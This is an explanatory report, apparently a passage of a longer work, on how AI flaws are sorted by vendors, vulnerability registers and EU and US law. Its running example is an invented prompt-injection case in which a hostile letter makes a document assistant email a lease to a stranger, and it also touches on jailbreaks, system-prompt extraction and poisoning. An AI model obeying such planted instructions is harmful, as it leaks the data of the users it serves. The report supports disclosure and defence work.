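| | Learned flaw, such as obeying hostile letters | Software flaw, such as the vLLM chain | Risky default, as with Ray or MCP |
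|---|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Retrain where possible, check for side effects, and tell users what risk remains | Publish weights in a format that can't run code, and pass on reports about other people's software | Tell deployers which tools and permissions the model was tested with |
| **Framework maintainer** | Treat model output as untrusted, and make it easy to limit what a model can do | Fix the code, update bundled components, and publish an advisory | Ship the safer setting where practical, and put warnings where users will see them |
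| **Host** | Isolate the running model, and announce any change of weights | Install updates, restart servers, and restrict exposed features until then | Keep internal interfaces off the internet, and require a login |
| **Deployer** | Restrict tools, test with its own documents, and drop uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk | Know which components it depends on, and get confirmation from the host that they are up to date | Read the security guidance, and never let outsiders' text choose a command |
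| **Defender** | Repeat attack tests after each change of model, and watch how it uses its tools | Check versions, including those of bundled components, and replace exposed credentials | Search for open interfaces, including those whose CVE records are disputed |

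## How vendors and vulnerability registers sort reports

Dividing the work this way helps only if people who find flaws can reach someone able to act. Suppose a researcher discovers that instructions in a letter can make a product like the document assistant email a lease to a stranger. She could report this as a leak of customers' documents, a prompt injection, or a jailbreak that gets past the model's training. Each description is roughly accurate, but a vendor might pay for the first report, argue about the second and send the third to another department.

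### What 264 vendors say they accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) give the detailed results of their study of AI vendors' disclosure policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took companies from nine AI categories in the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and left out those that only put a chatbot on their website. For each of the remaining 264, they looked for a policy in security.txt files (where websites list their security contacts), on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's own site.

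The researchers found 168 policies and searched them for AI terms. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities. They split the relevant text into 422 passages, each with a single idea, and labelled them by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One then labelled the rest.

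Of the vendors, 36% had no reporting channel, 8% gave only a contact address, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Model providers did best, with only 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI issues. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, so someone who finds a flaw in the pipeline may have more trouble reporting it than someone who finds one in a well-known model. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That is plausible for some of them, but the attacks on exposed Ray clusters show that machine-learning software can be easy to reach.

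The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 vendors "proactive" because these vendors said how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, added AI products or attack types to their ordinary rules with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI issues to a separate form or address and paid no reward for them.

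The largest group, with 115 vendors, was "silent", meaning that they accepted security reports but had not updated their policies for AI. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. The coding-tool company Cursor, for example, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had patched a flaw that let prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Another 49 silent vendors used bounty platforms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, that had added AI categories to their report forms. A researcher could select "prompt injection" on the form without knowing whether the vendor would accept the report.

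The remaining 103 vendors were labelled "restrictive", a rather misleading name for most of them, because 96 had no channel for any kind of report and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. The travel company Tripadvisor ruled out attacks on its AI systems altogether, while the bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary.

### How the description affects acceptance

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives some of the 140 mentions they found.

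| How the policy describes the flaw | Times in scope | Total mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 29 | 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

These numbers are very small. If one more of the seven policies had accepted hallucinations, the share would have doubled to 29%. The mentions are also not independent, because a vendor with a long list can appear in several rows. The numbers reflect vendors' written rules, which may differ from how they handled reports.

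Subject to those limits, the researchers found that vendors most consistently accept flaws described by the security goal they break. Vendors are less consistent about flaws named after an attack or described by a harm outside traditional security, such as false or offensive text. So describing the harm helps only if security teams already deal with that kind of harm. The researcher with the lease would probably do best to begin her report with the leaked document.

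It is less clear that an attack's name makes vendors less likely to accept it. The policies mentioned seven attack types 58 times and accepted them 40 times (69%). Without jailbreaking, the figure is 37 of 47 (79%), not far below the 91% for broken security goals. Vendors may care mostly about what an attack usually achieves. Model extraction threatens a vendor's own intellectual property, whereas a jailbreak often gives the attacker only an answer the model was supposed to refuse.

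The vendors' reasons for exclusions support this reading. Eight said the excluded issues had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results could not be reproduced, and four considered the risk low. Google, for example, explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Only two vendors cited the lack of a possible patch, although this reason is prominent in NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models.

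A vendor can fairly ask for evidence of impact, and several that excluded a type of AI flaw made exceptions for demonstrated harm. The demand for a reproducible result is harder to defend if it means that an attack must work every time, because one that works in 30 of 100 attempts is often good enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The label can also change how much a vendor pays. Of 33 bug bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list for AI flaws and other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor's top reward for an AI flaw was higher than its top reward for an ordinary one.

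### OpenAI's exclusions and Microsoft's severity classes

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its November 2025 CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its usage policies. OpenAI treats these as model safety issues rather than security issues and asks people to report them through other channels. It generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software that it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers.

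The second line may exclude more than the first. If planted text got a hosted chatbot to reveal a user's files, the attack would break confidentiality and seems to meet the policy's definition of a security vulnerability. But OpenAI could fix the problem on its servers and would generally not assign a CVE. The same flaw in a program that users install could receive one. A missing CVE record therefore doesn't show that OpenAI rejected a report, and the person who sent it might still receive a bounty. OpenAI also won't assign identifiers for misconfigurations, so a server it left open by mistake would not appear in the register under this policy.

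Microsoft built AI flaws into the scale it uses to rate ordinary ones. Its original announcement, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, introduced three classes in 2023:

- Inference manipulation changes a model's response to a particular input without changing the model. It includes injected commands and adversarial examples.
- Model manipulation corrupts a model during training, through its data, code or settings. A report has to show that the effect remains in the finished model.
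- Inferential information disclosure means working out secrets from a model's answers, such as its training data, its weights or another user's input.

Microsoft kept many attacks on AI systems in its older categories. Copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account counts as ordinary information disclosure, while building a close imitation by sending the model many queries counts as inferential disclosure. The company may lose much the same asset either way, but the first attack exploits a flaw in the storage settings and the second uses the model's normal interface. Similarly, changing the stored weights directly is ordinary tampering, whereas poisoning them during training is model manipulation.

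Microsoft chooses a category mainly by how an attack works, but it uses other criteria to rate severity. In the current classification, it rates prompt injection as critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to important. For model theft, the rating depends on how confidential the weights are, so an exact imitation of a model whose weights are already public would rate as low.

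The classification originally listed extracting a service's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) as a type of vulnerability, but Microsoft now says it is not one. Microsoft also handles reports of harmful content separately. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation and does not rate its severity.

The two companies therefore agree more than their documents first suggest. Neither gives a security rating or a CVE to a jailbreak that merely produces forbidden text for the person who wrote it. They differ more over hosted services. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft published CVEs for three information-disclosure flaws in its Copilot assistants, which it had already fixed without customers having to act. OpenAI generally would not have assigned CVEs to flaws like these. Any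 difference in the two companies' CVE counts would partly reflect their policies on assigning CVEs.

Google and Anthropic took other approaches to jailbreaks, at least until Piao and colleagues stopped collecting policies in August 2025. Google had a separate reward programme for abuse risks, which it described as often inherent to a product's features, and assessed reports by both impact and probability. Anthropic invited reports about the safety of its models and had expanded its bug bounty to cover its safeguards, so a technique that OpenAI excluded from its CVE policy might have earned a reward from Anthropic. These rules may well have changed since, because the researchers found 205 AI-related changes to 46 vendors' policies between 2018 and 2025.

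### The weakness entry for prompt injection

A register can record a prompt injection without attributing the flaw to the model. The CWE list has an entry for this type of mistake, CWE-1427, which someone at the security company Praetorian submitted in June 2024. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the page with the entry's text from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a *product* that builds prompts from outside data so that the model can't tell a user's text from the developer's instructions.

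This wording places the mistake in the application that assembles the prompt, as the component rule would. The entry is a child of CWE-77, the weakness type for command injection, so it also groups prompt injection with a familiar kind of flaw. But the entry lists training that failed to allow for malicious input as one of the stages at which the weakness can arise, so the model may be partly at fault.

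MITRE marks its *CWE-1427* entry as suitable for classifying real vulnerabilities. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an example from GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only some users may read. The record names GitLab and its affected versions, including 17.7 versions before 17.7.4, so a customer could tell whether to update, even though the underlying model might still follow planted instructions in another product.

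Another, even more specific record lists the function that handled the hostile input in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an AI agent program, along with the change that repaired it and a safe version, 2.53.0. NVIDIA wants CVEs to track this kind of discrete, fixable flaw. However, the repair may be less complete than the word "neutralization" suggests, because language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

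CWE-1427 doesn't cover every attack that people call prompt injection. According to its guidance, jailbreaking may have a different root cause, and so may an attack that arrives in a source the application should not have trusted. The landlord's letter might therefore belong under another entry. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record covers this possibility with a second weakness type, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Because of these limits, the 29 CVE records that CIRCL shows as referring to CWE-1427 are not a count of all recorded prompt injections.

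Registers and vendors can also disagree about whether a report describes a vulnerability. One of the 29 records concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant could be manipulated into revealing its system prompt. The security company VulnCheck, acting as the CNA, assigned it an identifier and a medium severity score, reasoning that the hidden instructions could help someone design further attacks. Under Microsoft's current classification, the same discovery in a Microsoft product would not count as a vulnerability.

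The CWE list has a related entry, CWE-1426, for products that fail to check a generative model's output. MITRE puts both entries in a group of weaknesses specific to AI technology, inside a larger group related to AI products, so people can search either group without first deciding what "AI vulnerability" means. CWE-1426 seems to fit the LangChain flaw, which INCIBE classified only as unsafe deserialization.

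### Which records the National Vulnerability Database completes

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, takes in every published CVE record. Even a correct record can be hard to use, so NVD staff have traditionally "enriched" each one. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, they add a weakness type, a severity score if there isn't one, and a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. A firm's scanner can compare that list with what the firm has installed.

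NIST could not keep up. In a notice of April 2026, NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that the first three months of 2026 brought nearly a third more than the same months of 2025. Its staff enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog remained. From 15 April, NIST has therefore given priority to three groups of CVEs:

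- those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which it aims to enrich within one business day
- those in software that the US federal government uses
- those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it.

Other CVEs still enter the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into the unscheduled group as well. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will consider the request as resources allow.

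NIST's notice doesn't mention AI libraries, so its effect on them has to be inferred. The Trivy hijack would have priority because CISA listed it as exploited. A widely used inference server might qualify for priority because a federal agency runs it, or because critical software includes programs with direct or privileged access to computing resources. But the examples of critical software in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) are products such as operating systems, hypervisors and login management systems, and it's unclear whether a model server belongs with them. A new agent framework with a few thousand users, no known attacks and no federal customers would probably have to wait.

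If the firm with the document assistant used such a framework, a scanner that relied on NIST's product statements could miss a flaw that had a valid CVE record. Less information would be missing if the CNA had supplied the affected versions itself, as in the records for GitLab and DeepSeek-Reasonix. Advisory databases such as OSV also list affected packages. It would help the firm to know which of these sources its scanner uses.

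NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. This avoids duplicated work, but a vendor's scores for flaws in its own product now get a second opinion less often. That could matter for AI software, where vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw.

NIST's records of prompt injection flaws may also lose some detail. Its staff choose weakness types from a shortened version of the CWE list, and CIRCL shows CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, only in a different view of the list. If the shortened version lacks that entry, staff would have to use a broader type, such as command injection, and anyone searching for prompt injection flaws would have to rely on the type the CNA assigned.

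None of NIST's three criteria depends on whether a flaw is in a model or in the software around it. They give priority to flaws that attackers have used and products that matter to the government, which is a reasonable way to ration staff time. But flaws in newly written software will tend to meet them less often, and a lot of AI software is new.

### Whether AI flaws need their own reporting system

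Some researchers think vulnerability registers are the wrong place for many model flaws, even if the registers work well. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes two early cases that were handled differently. Researchers found that they could imitate the model in Proofpoint's email filter by collecting the scores it gave to many messages, and this flaw received the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. A weakness that the security company Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's malware detector received no CVE, although a coordination centre published a note about it.

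The component rule might explain the difference, since Proofpoint could limit the information it gave out without changing its model. Cattell and colleagues see the cases as evidence that the disclosure system had no settled way to judge such flaws. They also point out that a model is expected to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for some new training data. A report of an easy method for getting any email past the filter is much more valuable. Deciding when a set of errors amounts to a flaw is therefore partly a statistical question.

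Their proposal replaces "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that a model's developer has set for it. The developer states these in a model card, a public description of what the model is for and where it is known to fail. A biased hiring model could have a flaw in this sense even if nobody attacked it. The process would work as follows:

1. A user submits inputs, together with outputs that the model should not have given, and explains how they contradict the model card.
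2. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour is in scope.
3. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the user.
4. If the report succeeds, the system keeps the examples and tests later versions of the model against them.

The last step suits learned flaws, which can return after retraining. The panel also addresses the problem that the vendor of a hosted model may be the only party able to check a claim about it.

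The proposal's weak point is the model card, which vendors write themselves. One of the sample entries states that a model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. A vendor could use such a statement to avoid almost any report about hostile letters. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it becomes widespread, even if the vendor never planned for it. They don't specify how many users that would take. Because each card is different, the same behaviour could be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. That is sensible for judging a particular model, but it would make totals in a register hard to compare.

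Later proposals go beyond a register. Piao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Longpre and others call for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. The relay would help someone who finds a flaw in an application but can't tell which company's model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend a simpler solution, in which application vendors either forward such reports or disclose which models they use.

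The leaked lease illustrates the case for existing channels. A vendor has to stop the leak whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection, and its security team already knows how to receive a report, keep it confidential and agree on a publication date. Bounty platforms have also added AI flaws to their existing priority scales. Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing*, for instance, rates models with excessive permissions P2.

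Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors take this view, since 82% have no rules specific to AI. This is weak evidence because nearly half of those vendors have no disclosure channel at all. The researchers argue more convincingly that people expect more of AI products than of earlier software. For example, many people would blame a chatbot's maker if it wrote an abusive letter, but wouldn't blame a spell-checker's maker if it corrected the spelling in one.

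Existing channels do little about that second kind of complaint. Of the AI incidents in the study that involved these vendors, 41% concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such content. The 41% figure is probably too high, because the incident data come largely from news stories. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least monitor these problems and offer a dedicated way to report them, but do not ask vendors to treat them as vulnerabilities.

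Separate handling seems reasonable for a chatbot's offensive answers, which need different expertise and don't have to be kept secret from an attacker. It is riskier for flaws like the one in LangChain, where hostile text, a model's tendency to obey it and a missing line of code all contributed. If the vendor had separate addresses for safety and security, the person reporting the attack would have to work out which part was at fault before anyone at the vendor had looked at it. A vendor with one address for all reports can do that sorting itself, referring the missing line to its programmers and the hostile text to whoever trains or tests the model.

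## What law and official guidance require

Vendors can change their own rules for reports whenever they like, but laws are harder to change. One law now gives some companies only 24 hours to report an attack. Legislators have mostly named a type of product or model, chosen who is responsible for it, and required that party to keep it secure, without trying to define an AI vulnerability. Whether a law covers a hijacked library or a hostile letter therefore depends as much on who supplied the product, and how, as on where the flaw was.

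### The AI Act's list of AI-specific vulnerabilities

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main security duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A firm that builds a system for its own staff can therefore be both provider and deployer. The document assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only answers questions about leases, but it could be if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

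Under Article 15, high-risk systems have to withstand outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting "system vulnerabilities". The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also requires measures, where appropriate, against "AI specific vulnerabilities". It lists these as:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components used in training
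- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list is close to the narrow definition, and most of it would fit the NIST taxonomy. Prompt injection does not appear by name, but it might count as an input designed to make a model err, or as one of the "model flaws", a term the article does not define. The omission may not matter much, because a model that obeys a landlord's letter seems to fit either description.

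However, the duty is broader than the list. An open server is not specific to AI, but it is a weak point in the system. Recital 76, an explanatory passage in the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), distinguishes attacks on training data and trained models from attacks through a system's other digital assets or the underlying infrastructure. Under the recital, the provider should deal with both, taking the infrastructure into account "as appropriate". Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create duties themselves. Still, this one is good evidence that legislators saw the difference between model flaws and pipeline flaws and chose to make the provider responsible for both.

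The article's sentence about outsiders does not clearly cover theft, because copying weights from an open server does not change how the system behaves. But the list includes confidentiality attacks, and the article also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity in general.

Accidents come under a separate paragraph on robustness, which covers errors and faults in the system or its environment and suggests backups. LiteLLM's memory outage would fall under it if the outage brought down a high-risk system. Nolte argues in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider whose system has just failed may not know whether an attacker caused it, so it makes sense to prepare for accidents and attacks together.

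Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies to one group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to another from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the first group is stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and the second is AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

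### The most capable models and their infrastructure

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely through the products and services that use them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The article's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not these duties.

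activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its "physical infrastructure", joining the two even more directly than Article 15 does. It doesn't mention the software in between, such as the inference server, but the accompanying recital fills much of that gap. The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends protection across the model's whole life where appropriate, and the full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. It also lists accidental leaks, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures. Circumvention would presumably include jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves out of its CVE policy.

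The European Commission's *Recital 114* states that the duty is the same whether the developer offers the model alone or inside a product. The duty is harder to apply to open weights, which other people run on their own machines. The article does not specify whose infrastructure it means, but "the physical infrastructure of the model" probably means the infrastructure that the developer controls, since it would be strange to hold the developer responsible for the document assistant's rented GPUs.

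### Vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without AI. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" describes a model's tendency to obey instructions in hostile letters fairly well. The definition doesn't distinguish between code and weights, so if a vendor sells an assistant with a model inside it, a flaw in what the model has learned is also a flaw of the product.

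It is harder to tell whether the CRA applies when a developer publishes only a model's weights, because the law defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. A lawyer could argue that a safetensors file is not software because it contains no code, or that its numbers should count as code because they control what the system does. Pickle files, which are more dangerous, do contain code, so on a literal reading the law would cover them more clearly than safetensors files.

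Whether the CRA covers a product also depends on how the product reaches its users. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the guidance as covering software that users obtain and operate on their side. A web application that people use only through a browser is not covered unless it supports a covered product. The same assistant could therefore be covered as a desktop program but not as a website, even with identical weights and flaws.

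Processing on a manufacturer's own servers counts as part of a product if the product needs it to work, but cloud services that someone else designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility do not. If a vendor's desktop assistant sends questions to another company's hosted model, the vendor is responsible for the desktop program, but the model may well be outside the product. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers cloud providers of medium size or larger.

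Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the duty has begun. It applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's good-faith test does not trigger it. The manufacturer has to send:

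1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available

The mention of mitigating measures is useful for learned flaws, because a vendor can report a containment step such as restricting the email tool.

The European Union puts hijacks in a separate category, which avoids the CVE register's difficulty in deciding whether malicious code is a vulnerability. Manufacturers have to report "severe incidents", and the EU's example is an attacker getting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release updates. The first two deadlines are the same as for exploited vulnerabilities, and the final report is due a month after the second notification. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the guidance does not treat internal build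 and publishing systems as part of the product. An attack through one of them can still be a severe incident, so a manufacturer may have to report a hijack even if the product's own code was sound.

The CRA's other main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take care when choosing components, including free ones, and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will have to deal with it in its own product, report it to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix it has written. A company selling a product that contains vLLM could not wait for five other parties to act. These duties work less well when the component is a model, because the manufacturer can report the flaw to the developer but usually has no repaired weights to share.

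### Where the two EU laws meet

Some products will be subject to both laws. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI product that meets the CRA's essential security requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The manufacturer still has to meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

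Under Recital 51 of the CRA, a manufacturer's risk assessment should take "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" into account, so scanning for outdated libraries is not enough to pass this test. The laws therefore treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a group of risks within product security, much as the CWE list includes a group of AI weaknesses.

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start nine days before the CRA's main requirements, so for those nine days a provider will have to show compliance with Article 15 without a CRA duty in force to rely on. The lack of detailed guidance is a much bigger problem. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish something on how the two laws interact, but the Commission's July guidance mainly acknowledges the overlap.

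### A hijacked library followed by a hostile letter

Suppose the firm with the document assistant is in the EU, and attackers publish a malicious version of an open-source library it uses. The library steals the firm's cloud password. A month later, a letter causes the assistant to email a lease to a stranger. Both attacks happen after 11 September 2026, and the assistant is not high-risk.

Responsibility for reporting the hijack depends on how the library's publisher makes money. As Orrick explains the guidance, a company that charges for the library is its manufacturer. If the company also offers a free version, it is only a "steward" of that version and has lighter duties, even if the attackers altered both versions in the same way. An individual who gives the software away is outside the CRA.

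It is also unclear when stewards have to start reporting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) gives the September date for manufacturers, then immediately includes stewards among those who must report, to the extent that they are involved in a product's development. But ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page describes the stewards' duty as coming "once applicable". Either way, the CRA exempts stewards from fines, so they would not be fined for waiting.

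The firm has no duty to report either attack under the CRA, since it built the assistant for its own staff and does not market it. But EU data protection law covers breaches of personal data whether the attacker used a stolen password or manipulated the model. If either attack exposed personal data, such as tenants' names and addresses, the firm generally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

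The answer changes if the firm bought the assistant from a vendor and installed it, because the vendor is then a manufacturer. If the malicious library reached customers through the vendor's own update, the vendor almost certainly has to report a severe incident. If the firm's computer downloaded the library directly from a public index, the attack bypassed the vendor's release process, and it is less certain that the vendor has to report it.

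The hostile letter probably counts as active exploitation of a vulnerability in the vendor's product, because someone malicious used a flaw to make the assistant do something its owner had not permitted. Whether the vendor must report it may depend on how the vendor counts flaws. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability if they already knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. A vendor that treats prompt injection as one long-standing vulnerability could claim this exemption. If the vulnerability is instead the particular route from an untrusted letter to an unrestricted email tool, it is probably new, and the vendor has 24 hours to report it. The second reading seems better because it describes something the vendor can repair and its customers can act on.

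| | Hijacked library | Hostile letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Library's publisher** | Reports a severe incident if it sells the library; lighter duties or none if it is free | No duty |
| **The firm, if it built the assistant for its own staff** | No CRA report; may have to notify the data protection regulator | Same |
| **Vendor of an installed assistant** | Reports if its own release process spread the malicious code; otherwise unclear | Probably reports an exploited vulnerability |
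| **Vendor of a browser-only assistant** | Generally outside the CRA; other laws may apply | Same |
| **Model's developer** | No duty, because its model was not involved | Has to reduce systemic risks if Article 55 covers the model, but one leaked lease is unlikely to be a serious incident |

If the assistant became high-risk, its provider would also have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. The hostile letter fits the article easily because it changes what the system does. The hijacked library only stole a password, so it would fall under the general requirement for appropriate cybersecurity.

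### Stolen weights in American law

The main American state laws on advanced AI address severe harm and treat the theft of model weights as one possible cause. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

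Accessing, modifying or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation is such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intruder could therefore copy all of the weights of a company's best model without meeting this part of the definition. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. This requirement covers the server as well as the model, but lets the developer choose the protections.

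The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined reportable incidents more broadly. Theft of, or unauthorised access to, a frontier model's weights would have counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments moved the Act closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording is a better guide to what legislators considered than to what developers will have to report. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

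Neither law would cover the document assistant's leaked lease. They would cover a hijacked library only if it led to one of the severe events they describe.

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill that Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May 2024, defined an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" as a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit to undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its examples were poisoning, evasion, attacks on privacy and abuse. As in Article 15, the general wording could include an open server, but every example concerns the model or its data. The bill would also have had the government adapt the National Vulnerability Database and the CVE process to AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so it offers a possible definition but has no legal force.

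### Official guidance and the roles it names

Government guidance tends to be more specific than law about who should do what, partly because it isn't legally binding. In 2026, Australia's cyber security agency and allied agencies published advice on supply-chain risks in AI and machine learning. The advice is for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. Its scope includes both poisoned data and compromised libraries, so in practice it is close to the broad definition of an AI vulnerability.

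The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, defines roles in more detail. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators put one into use, and data custodians control the data it relies on. The code also covers end users and other people the system affects, but places most duties on the first three groups. The firm with the document assistant could have all three roles, because it put the system together, runs it and controls the search index.

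The code justifies separate guidance for AI by citing risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which a supporter of the narrow definition would also cite. However, its 13 principles include securing infrastructure and the supply chain. It also calls for developers to plan for cases where they can't provide an update, which is more realistic for learned flaws than a simple duty to patch.

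ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which buyers can require in a contract. Following the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act or the CRA. A company would need to check which standards the EU has formally accepted for each law.

### Events that two regimes claim and events that none does

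These texts mostly assign duties by role and product, and the heaviest duties fall on whoever makes or sells a product. Deployers have fewer duties, even though they often have the technical ability to contain a flaw. None of the texts requires a company to decide whether a flaw is in the model or the pipeline before it accepts responsibility. Where they list flaws specific to AI, the list adds to a general duty of security.

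The same event can fall under several laws. Suppose a company sells an installed recruitment tool that counts as high-risk, and a malicious CV causes it to reveal other applicants' details. From December 2027, the company would have to show that it had met Article 15 of the AI Act. It would also have to report the exploited flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours, and the employers using the tool might have to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their reporting procedures so that a single event doesn't produce inconsistent notifications.

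Other events may not trigger any duty to report. If a hostile letter gets a browser-only assistant to reveal a company's pricing plans, the CRA generally doesn't apply, the assistant isn't high-risk, and no personal data has leaked. The vendor might have duties as a cloud provider if it is large enough and the disruption is serious enough, but otherwise the customer may have to rely on its contract. Someone who maintains a library for free may also have no duty to report that it was hijacked, even if thousands of companies use it. Companies that sell products containing the library would have to report only what happened to their own products.
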